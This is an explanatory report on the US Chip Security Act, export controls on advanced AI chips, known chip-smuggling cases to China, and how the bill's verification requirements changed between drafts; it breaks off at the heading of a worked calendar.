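# The Chip Security Act and the location verification of exported AI chips

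## The Chip Security Act and the export controls behind it

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would make the Commerce Department require a reliable way to detect whether an exported AI chip has been diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025. In November 2026 Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer named it among three chip bills that Congress should pass, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026). The allegations concerned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. By early December the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that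 House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three bills into the annual defense bill, and that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. Scott had not previously signaled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Why the United States restricts AI chips

The chips at issue are the processors that train and run large AI models in data centers. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, so a country that cannot buy them in quantity will find it harder to build one. The export controls are based on this reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes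 and enforces export controls, issued the first set on October 7, 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

The official reason is mostly military. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) puts it simply: the US does not want the Chinese military to benefit from Nvidia's chips. BIS went into more detail in its newest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. There the agency listed what a hostile state could do with enough computing power, including developing weapons of mass destruction, coordinating cyber-espionage and spreading disinformation. (Readers who look up the rule will find "SI", for super intelligence, where everyone else writes AI. An executive order changed the term.)

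The same chip can train a model for weapons design or a shopping assistant, so the controls also apply to ordinary Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as keeping companies based in China from getting the computing power for frontier models, whether military or civilian.

American officials also want the rest of the world to build its AI on American hardware, and some include China in that. When BIS loosened the rules in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in a BIS press release that selling one model of Nvidia chip to China under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." This goal conflicts with the aim of restricting exports, which helps explain why the policy has moved in both directions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion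 Rule, a worldwide system of tiered licensing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It eased sales to China in January 2026, then formally scrapped the rule in November 2026 while adding new restrictions of its own.

### Licenses, exports, reexports and transfers

An export license is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The seller applies to BIS, describing the goods, their destination and who will use them, and BIS decides together with other agencies. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial", it will probably refuse. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application on its merits and may still refuse.

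US law applies to three kinds of movement, and the Chip Security Act takes its definitions from the same statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018:

- An *export* is a shipment from the United States to another country. A server maker in California sends a rack of Nvidia machines to a data center in Malaysia.
- A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The Malaysian data center sells the rack to a company in China.
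- An *in-country transfer* is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The Malaysian data center hands the rack to a different company across town.

The last two need not involve any American, but US controls still apply because they stay with the chip. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the controls to foreign goods that depend on US technology, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and that never enter the United States. BIS kept the provision's worldwide scope in the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

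Whether a controlled chip needs a license depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. This group includes China, with Hong Kong, and BIS treats Macau the same way. Exporters also need licenses for two other groups that raise security or missile concerns (D:1 and D:4) and, since November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents can be exempt from the requirement in those five countries if the exporter files certain reports.

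The license requirement also depends on who owns the buyer. An exporter needs a license to ship these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operates, a requirement that Holland & Knight (2026) trace to November 2023. For example, an exporter can generally ship Nvidia's best chips to a German firm in Frankfurt without a license, but needs one to ship them to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in the same building.

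### How classifications decide which chips fall under control

BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers that contain such chips are listed under 4A090, where the 4 stands for computers. A ".z" at the end of another number marks a product that is listed for a different reason, such as encryption, but is also powerful enough to count as an advanced AI chip or computer.

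What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. To get it, one takes the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The highest result across the chip's modes is the one that counts:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. That is more than three times the October 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800.

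That rule also closed a loophole. The 2022 version controlled chips based on both their processing performance and how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed models for China with slower connections. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed test and added one for "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The National Law Review explains that a chip is controlled if it exceeds the threshold for either TPP or performance density. Without the density test, a buyer could have made up for the limit on each chip by buying many small, efficient ones.

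The text that Cotton introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines a "covered integrated circuit product" as one classified under 3A090, 4A090, 3A001.z or 4A003.z, or under a successor or substantially similar number. ("Covered chip" is a convenient short form, but it includes whole computers.) The bill sets no performance threshold. Because it relies on these classifications instead, Congress doesn't have to rewrite the law for each generation of hardware, and BIS can widen or narrow the bill's reach by changing its own list.

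### Which Nvidia chips could go to China in late 2026

Until January 2026, BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications to export any of these chips to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new licensing policy into effect on January 15. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It did not mention Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H200, but Blackwell's B200 is well over both limits according to its published specifications.

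| Chip | TPP (limit: 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit: 6,500 GB/s) | BIS policy on exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls just under the first limit, so BIS appears to have set the limit to fit chips it had already decided to allow.

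Case-by-case review comes with many conditions. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders. It may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips over the internet.

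The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the owner of an H200 already in a Singapore data center wants to send it to China, or if a Chinese company wants H200s for a site outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting the chip for a site in Shanghai than for one in Frankfurt.

The November 2026 rule tightened other parts of the system, but Washington was still allowing H200s into China case by case in early December, Faisal reported. Few were reaching China this way because Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still took in $2.4 billion in a single quarter from less advanced chips there. These rules are not fixed in statute. The January change took effect the day BIS published it, with no public comment period, and BIS could reverse it or extend it to Blackwell just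 as quickly. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months.

### What the government can see after delivery

Most checks happen before a chip ships. In May 2025 guidance, summarized in the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS advised exporters to look for warning signs such as a sudden jump in orders, a delivery address in a residential area, or a data center that lacks the equipment to run the chips it is buying. BIS also advised them to vet their customers and collect signed statements about who will use the chips and for what. These steps can stop careless smugglers but are weaker against careful ones, because much of the evidence comes from the buyer.

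Once the chips have arrived, the government has few means of knowing whether they are still there. American officials can visit a site to check that the chips are in place and properly used, but a visit shows only where the chips are that day, and the host government has to allow it. In October 2022, BIS warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies in countries that prevent such visits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

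A trading company in Malaysia could obtain a license for 500 servers, install them where it said it would, and truck them to a port eight months later. This would be plainly illegal, and each later sale probably would be too, but nothing would alert the US government. The American seller might not know, and might prefer not to ask. Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

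So the gap is more in detection than in law, and BIS has recently broadened the law further. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center needs a license if, after delivery, it begins supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, even when no chip moves. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Here too, BIS has to detect the change, and a location check would not reveal it because the chips would still be where they should be.

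The Chip Security Act is meant to supply missing information about where chips go. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The U.S. Senate text also tries to appeal to exporters by arguing that if the government could detect smuggling, it could be more flexible and let trusted partners have larger shipments with less delay. This argument has some merit. A license requirement for all of Malaysia or Singapore burdens many honest buyers to catch a few dishonest ones, and better information might make it unnecessary. But the Senate text only asks the Commerce Department for recommendations on loosening the controls, so exporters would be relying on the department's goodwill.

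### The defense bill as a vehicle

The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, is the bill in which Congress sets military policy each year, including ship purchases and soldiers' pay. Each chamber prepares its own version, to which members can add the text of other bills, and negotiators then merge the two. If both chambers pass the merged text and the president signs it, any added bills still in it become law without separate votes.

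Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. The Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its main powers over chips, became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The effort to add the three chip bills to the NDAA was public by mid-July 2026, when Beijing denounced it, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate committee's version contained the chip measures.

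A president can't veto one provision of the defense bill without also vetoing the military's budget plans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that he expects Trump will have to sign almost anything the bill contains, because Trump wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran. The risk for a chip measure is that negotiators will drop it before the bill reaches the president. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied against a similar proposal called the GAIN AI Act, and Congress dropped it from that year's defense bill.

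## How controlled chips reach China

Most of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from criminal cases and from reporters who search shipping and company records. Smugglers who aren't caught leave little evidence, so the known cases may overrepresent clumsier schemes. These cases still show in some detail how chips get from an American distributor to a buyer in China, and which checks failed along the way.

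### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a chip-smuggling network, in December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, and the rest were H100s, the previous model. The main buyer was Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who had pleaded guilty that October, along with his company, Hao Global. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

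Hsu bought from Lenovo, which supplies Nvidia hardware to other businesses. The Wire China traced the orders through the court papers. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight chips, so the order contained as many as 480 H100s, at about $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, so on paper there was no export and no need for a license. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo said that Hsu had lied to it, and nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part.

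In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount as a deposit on the next order, 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. At the time, exporters could ship these chips to Thailand without a license. BIS agents stopped the first batch in Atlanta in February.

After that, the smugglers sent chips through warehouses around New York. BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025) described the operation under oath in *Criminal Complaint*. The shipping orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Workers opened the boxes, tested the boards and covered Nvidia's labels with new ones for a brand called SANDKYAN, which does not seem to exist. They also relabeled the boxes as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan.

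US exporters have to declare their goods electronically. A New York shipping company declared controlled chips as adapters, marked them "no license required" and left the classification number blank. The declarations gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport and listed a Colorado company as the party behind the exports. When agents went to that company's address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. Filings like these went through for about two months.

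The scheme collapsed after agents received a tip on May 10, 2025, about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent visited the warehouse and asked a worker, in Mandarin, why he was changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes". BIS then removed more than $30 million worth of goods. The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million for their return, provided their own people could inspect them first. The inspectors came on May 27, and an associate wired the money to an account that the US government controlled. When the smugglers arrived with three trucks the next day, BIS formally detained the goods.

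Prosecutors have charged two more men, alleging that Fanyue Gong ran the relabeling and that Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing data center company, organized the inspectors. Both have pleaded not guilty.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026, in a larger case, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to the California server maker Super Micro Computer: Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro allegedly sent the servers to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The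 defendants allegedly also had to deceive people who came to look at the servers.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff held up some shipments and ordered audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes the indictment's account of how the defendants tried to get around these checks. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data center space for everything it was buying. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and a broker allegedly prepared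 some of the same dummies again, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and move them. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing so.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three men and says they deceived it too.

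Prosecutors have since brought similar cases. They charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. In October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, a California business owner. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

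Some routes are less obviously criminal. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had acquired Nvidia chips, and that some of these companies then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Only moving the chips abroad counts as an export, which may need a license.

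### End-use checks and their limits

The December 2025 inspection was what BIS calls an end-use check. Officials also make these visits before BIS decides on a license, to see whether the buyer's business is real. BIS posts a small number of export control officers at embassies to do the checks, with help from other embassy staff and visiting agents. As recently as 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Wire China reported that the bureau has lost staff steadily since the start of that year.

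More officers would help, but an officer looking at a rack of servers sees mostly labels. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached the copies to other machines. An inspector who checked those numbers against the sales records would have found that they matched. Switching on each machine and querying its chips electronically would be a better test, but it is slow for hundreds of servers, and boxed servers in a warehouse may have no power or network connection.

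### Estimates of the total

Estimates of chip smuggling to China usually start from a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS used press reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave a stock figure averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied about 100,000 H100s in stock as of December 2024. CNAS warned that these figures were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same goods. The estimate for all smuggling in 2024 was therefore wide, from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

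Epoch AI, a research group, published a larger estimate in April 2026. It is measured in "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power in which a more powerful Blackwell chip counts as more than one. The researchers added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, they estimated a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

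The bottom of the range is therefore about what the known evidence adds up to, and higher estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. Those assumptions matter for policy because smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the median estimate and most of it at the top of the range.

Trade statistics provide separate but inconclusive evidence of smuggling through Malaysia. A September 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling because smugglers have much more reason to hide goods when they leave Malaysia than when they reach China. However, two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for ordinary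 reasons, such as one recording where goods were made and the other recording where they last shipped from.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they were all H100s, which each draw around 1.4 kilowatts including their share of servers and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. The firm's figure is more recent than Epoch's, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

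No single known scheme comes close to these totals. Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips, while leading AI companies train their models on hundreds of thousands. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this size probably can't supply the largest training clusters, but could supply research institutes or military users that run simulations on smaller ones. Nvidia replies that China has plenty of domestic chips for its military. Some restricted buyers evidently still want Nvidia's chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on purchases by universities that the US government has blacklisted.

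### What Nvidia has said about smuggling

Nvidia played down the problem for much of 2025. In May, the company said stories of smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps or among live lobsters were "tall tales." The same month, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and pointed out that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons.

After Gatekeeper became public, Nvidia shifted to arguing, through a spokesperson quoted in The Wire China, that building data centers from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", partly because it does not support or repair restricted products. When prosecutors brought the Thailand case, Nvidia told CRN that its screening worked well, because the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us."

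The last two words matter because Nvidia sells mainly to partners such as server makers, and a smuggler can buy from them, as Hsu did from Lenovo. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said in Nvidia's defense that even if its own vetting is perfect, a server maker may fail to vet its customers, and Nvidia isn't really to blame for that. But this is also a reason not to treat Nvidia's sales records as evidence of where its chips end up. By December 2026, Huang was acknowledging to senators that smuggling happens.

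### Megaspeed and the Shanghai data center

Megaspeed is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips in its data centers. Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, founded it in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

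Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed violated export controls. In 2025, Megaspeed said it complied with US export rules, and Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion.

According to US authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed later imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both can be true, since Megaspeed could have bought the chips from server makers. The imports alone don't show that any chips went on to China.

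The evidence from Shanghai is more concrete. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*, summarized Bloomberg's reporting on documents that companies filed with Chinese regulators that November. The documents show that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell hardware at a data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. One of the firms had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, using an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral. Bloomberg looked up the cabinet's serial number, given in the filing, in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese manufacturer, as Bonifacic (2026) also reported in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

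BIS reviews license applications for Blackwell exports to China with a presumption of denial, so it is very unlikely that the cabinet arrived under a license. The serial number identifies the manufacturer, but it does not show who bought the cabinet next, who took it to China, or whether Gigabyte, Megaspeed or Nvidia knew where it was going.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use the best chips without bringing them into China, through remote access. It can rent chips in a Malaysian data center, for example, upload its data and code, train its model there, and download the result. The finished model is a large file that works as well in China as if it had been trained there.

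Until November 2026, such rentals were generally legal. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could not receive the chips without a license, but it could rent them from a data center owned by someone else. The November rule is meant to close this gap. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as bringing the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Unusually, BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

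The rule covers large rentals to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 330 Blackwell B200s, or fewer than five 72-chip cabinets. Smaller rentals can continue without a license. Some customers will presumably try to split a large job among several providers.

The rule took effect on November 19, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. It is an interim final rule, so BIS could put it into force before taking public comments. Under its new limits on shipments, goods already on their way on November 19 have until December 21 to arrive, and data centers with existing Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed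 or canceled after the rule came out. The firm suggests that Chinese labs may now train their models in China and use foreign data centers to run them. That would require chips in China, so the rule could also increase demand for smuggled chips.

### Which routes a location check could reveal

| Route | Could a location check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A buyer in the United States secretly exports the chips | Yes, if chips sold inside the United States can also be checked |
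| A company abroad sends the chips on to China and shows inspectors dummies | Yes, once the chips are supposed to be running |
| A Chinese-owned American company resells the chips in Southeast Asia | It could show the move, but not who owns the new user |
| A data center hands the chips to another company in the same city | Probably not |
| A Chinese company rents the chips over the internet | No |

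Location checks would work best against schemes like the one in the Super Micro case. A dummy server with the right sticker may satisfy an inspector, but it has no working Nvidia chip to respond to an electronic check. However, a real server that is still in its box can't respond either. Company-1 allegedly kept its dummies in warehouses, and a smuggler could say for months that the goods were in storage, waiting for a data center to open. So the seller or BIS would need to set a deadline for chips to come online, and someone would have to follow up when they don't. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China within weeks, so even with a fairly short deadline, the government might only learn about chips that had already gone. A missed deadline would still give the seller a reason to refuse the next order.

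For remote access, the useful evidence is records of who pays for the computing time and who owns that customer. Data centers have these records, but a customer can hide behind a front company, just as a buyer of servers can.

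## What the bill would require

Sponsors rewrote the Chip Security Act several times between May 2025 and June 2026. Every version requires a way to check whether an exported AI chip has been diverted. The later versions give the Commerce Department twice as long to impose this requirement and much more freedom in how to do it. They also add exemptions and a power to waive the requirements altogether.

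Some of the biggest differences come from several places where the drafters swapped "shall" and "may". In a US statute, "shall" requires an action and "may" permits it.

### The version of May 2025

Senator Cotton's bill would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification, which means checking where a chip is using evidence beyond its holder's word. The Senate text would have required every covered chip to have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exported it, reexported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The text made no exception for friendly countries or trusted buyers, so a server for a bank in Toronto and one for a trading company in Malaysia would both have needed location checks.

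Cotton's bill left the method open, defining a chip security mechanism only as a software, firmware (the built-in code that runs a device's basic functions), hardware or physical security measure. It would have limited Commerce to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so the department could not have demanded technology that did not yet exist. Later versions keep that restriction in nearly the same words.

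The bill would also have required anyone with a license or other authorization to move a covered chip to report possible diversion or tampering. They would have had to tell the head of BIS promptly on getting "credible information" that the chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. For example, if a server maker's repair technician visited a customer's data center in Malaysia and found an empty room, the company would have had to report it, but this clause did not require the company to send a technician in the first place.

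Finally, the bill called for a study. Commerce and the Defense Department would have had a year to examine what else to add to chips, including protection against tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computing job a chip is running), and ways "to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had "illicitly acquired". The bill gave no examples of such modifications, but a kill switch, which would stop a chip from working once a smuggler had it, would fit the description. If Commerce found any of these measures appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of finishing the study.

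### How the text changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House companion a week after Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate bill. Two months later, a draft rewrite of the Senate text, dated July 15, 2025, moved the deadline from 180 days to a year and listed the kinds of checks that would count. It also let Commerce limit the bill to products for AI data centers and added a waiver. The draft was the first version to limit kill switches and hardware changes.

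Huizenga then tried to attach the bill to the fiscal year 2026 defense bill through the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). By this point the study no longer covered workload verification or ways to alter illicitly acquired chips. The text was unfinished, with a drafter's question still in brackets next to the clause about a government record of chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

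The largest change came in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on March 26, 2026, in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Every earlier version would have required location verification in some form. According to the passages that Rehman quotes, the committee's version would instead require "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Huizenga kept that wording when he offered the bill again in June as an amendment to the 2027 defense bill, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

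| Version | What a covered chip needs | Deadline | Reports to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | License holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering |
| August 2025, amendment | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | One year | Same as May 2025 |
| March 2026, House committee | A mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of illegal diversion | One year | The final rule must require a report when a check fails |
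| June 2026, amendment | Same as March 2026, but only as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations | One year | The final rule may require a report when a check fails |

The June version of the bill is similar to the March version, but two edits weaken it. The committee's text would have Commerce impose the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text changes this to "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself submits to Congress, so Commerce could limit the requirement by making modest recommendations. The June text also makes reports of failed checks optional, whereas the committee had made them compulsory.

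### Which text is live

The final requirements depend on the text that House and Senate negotiators are writing for the annual defense bill, which they had not released by early December 2026. On December 3, Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, still described the chip bills as measures that lawmakers "want included" in the package.

The negotiators can draw on at least two sources. One is Huizenga's June amendment, which he filed with the House Rules Committee, the body that decides which amendments the House will vote on. Its text shows what a leading sponsor wanted, but does not by itself show what the House agreed to. Another is a proposed manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill, S. 4784. A manager's amendment is a package of changes the senators in charge of a bill put together, often after bargaining with colleagues. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip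 export limits intensify*, reported that this one would require chip security mechanisms that allow verification if chips go to "countries of concern".

That description fits the March and June versions much better than the May 2025 one. It is too short to show whether the senators used the March or the June version on reporting, or on how closely Commerce must follow its own recommendations. Those are the first clauses to check when the final text comes out. Until then, Huizenga's June amendment is the best detailed guide to what the law would contain, so the rest of this section follows it unless another version is named.

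### From enactment to a final rule

Under the June text, Commerce begins an assessment on the day the bill becomes law, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It must identify possible mechanisms, estimate their costs, and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. It then recommends a set of mechanisms that would detect smuggling effectively, be technically feasible and cost-effective, and ensure American technology leadership. The last requirement has little to do with catching smugglers, and Commerce could use it to reject a method that works well but that foreign customers dislike.

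Under the amendment, the department must consult companies in the supply chain, universities, federally funded research centers, and experts in fields from firmware to privacy.

The assessment covers chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed". "Accessed" might include remote access, but the amendment mentions access only in the parts that order studies. The requirement that companies would eventually face covers only diversion.

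Commerce would have to report its results to three congressional committees within 210 days. The report would name the mechanisms that Commerce plans to propose, give a timetable, and include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips with such mechanisms. Under the May 2025 version, exporters would have waited two years for those recommendations. The current version calls for them before the mechanisms are in use, when Commerce would have no record of how well the mechanisms work.

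A proposed rule is due within 270 days of enactment, only 60 days after the report. Commerce has to ask the public how companies should share information securely, how they should file notifications, and which categories of people have to comply. The amendment orders Commerce to require that covered chips be secure, but it doesn't specify whether the designer, the server maker, the exporter or the data center is responsible. For a smaller firm that resells servers, whether it has to comply could matter more than anything else in the bill.

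The proposed rule must also explain how it would apply in countries with privacy laws or data localization laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. Such laws could stop a data center from sending information about its machines to a server abroad. The amendment directs Commerce to be flexible in these countries. That is sensible, although a data center might use a local privacy law to avoid checks.

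The final rule and the requirement are both due within a year of enactment, which leaves Commerce 95 days to read the comments and finish. The bill sets no penalty for the department if it misses the deadline.

### Later reviews

Two years after enactment, and annually for the next three years, Commerce must consider whether to improve the mechanisms. It must assess how well each possible improvement would work, whether it would slow the chips down, and whether it would introduce new security weaknesses. It must also estimate how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat the method on a large scale. This estimate is useful because a workaround that costs $50,000 per chip would put most smugglers out of business, but they could easily afford a single $50,000 expense that let them defeat the method on every chip.

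If Commerce finds a worthwhile improvement, the department may require it within two years of completing the review. Under the May 2025 version, Commerce would have had to require it. The August 2025 amendment suggested faster licensing as an incentive for chips that included the improvements. The June text still mentions incentives but gives no examples.

An unrelated provision of the amendment requires the Secretary of Defense to report within 180 days, and every year after that, on the use of AI by China's Rocket Force, the part of the Chinese military that operates its land-based missiles. The report must cover how the force is exploiting American and allied chips.

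### A worked calendar

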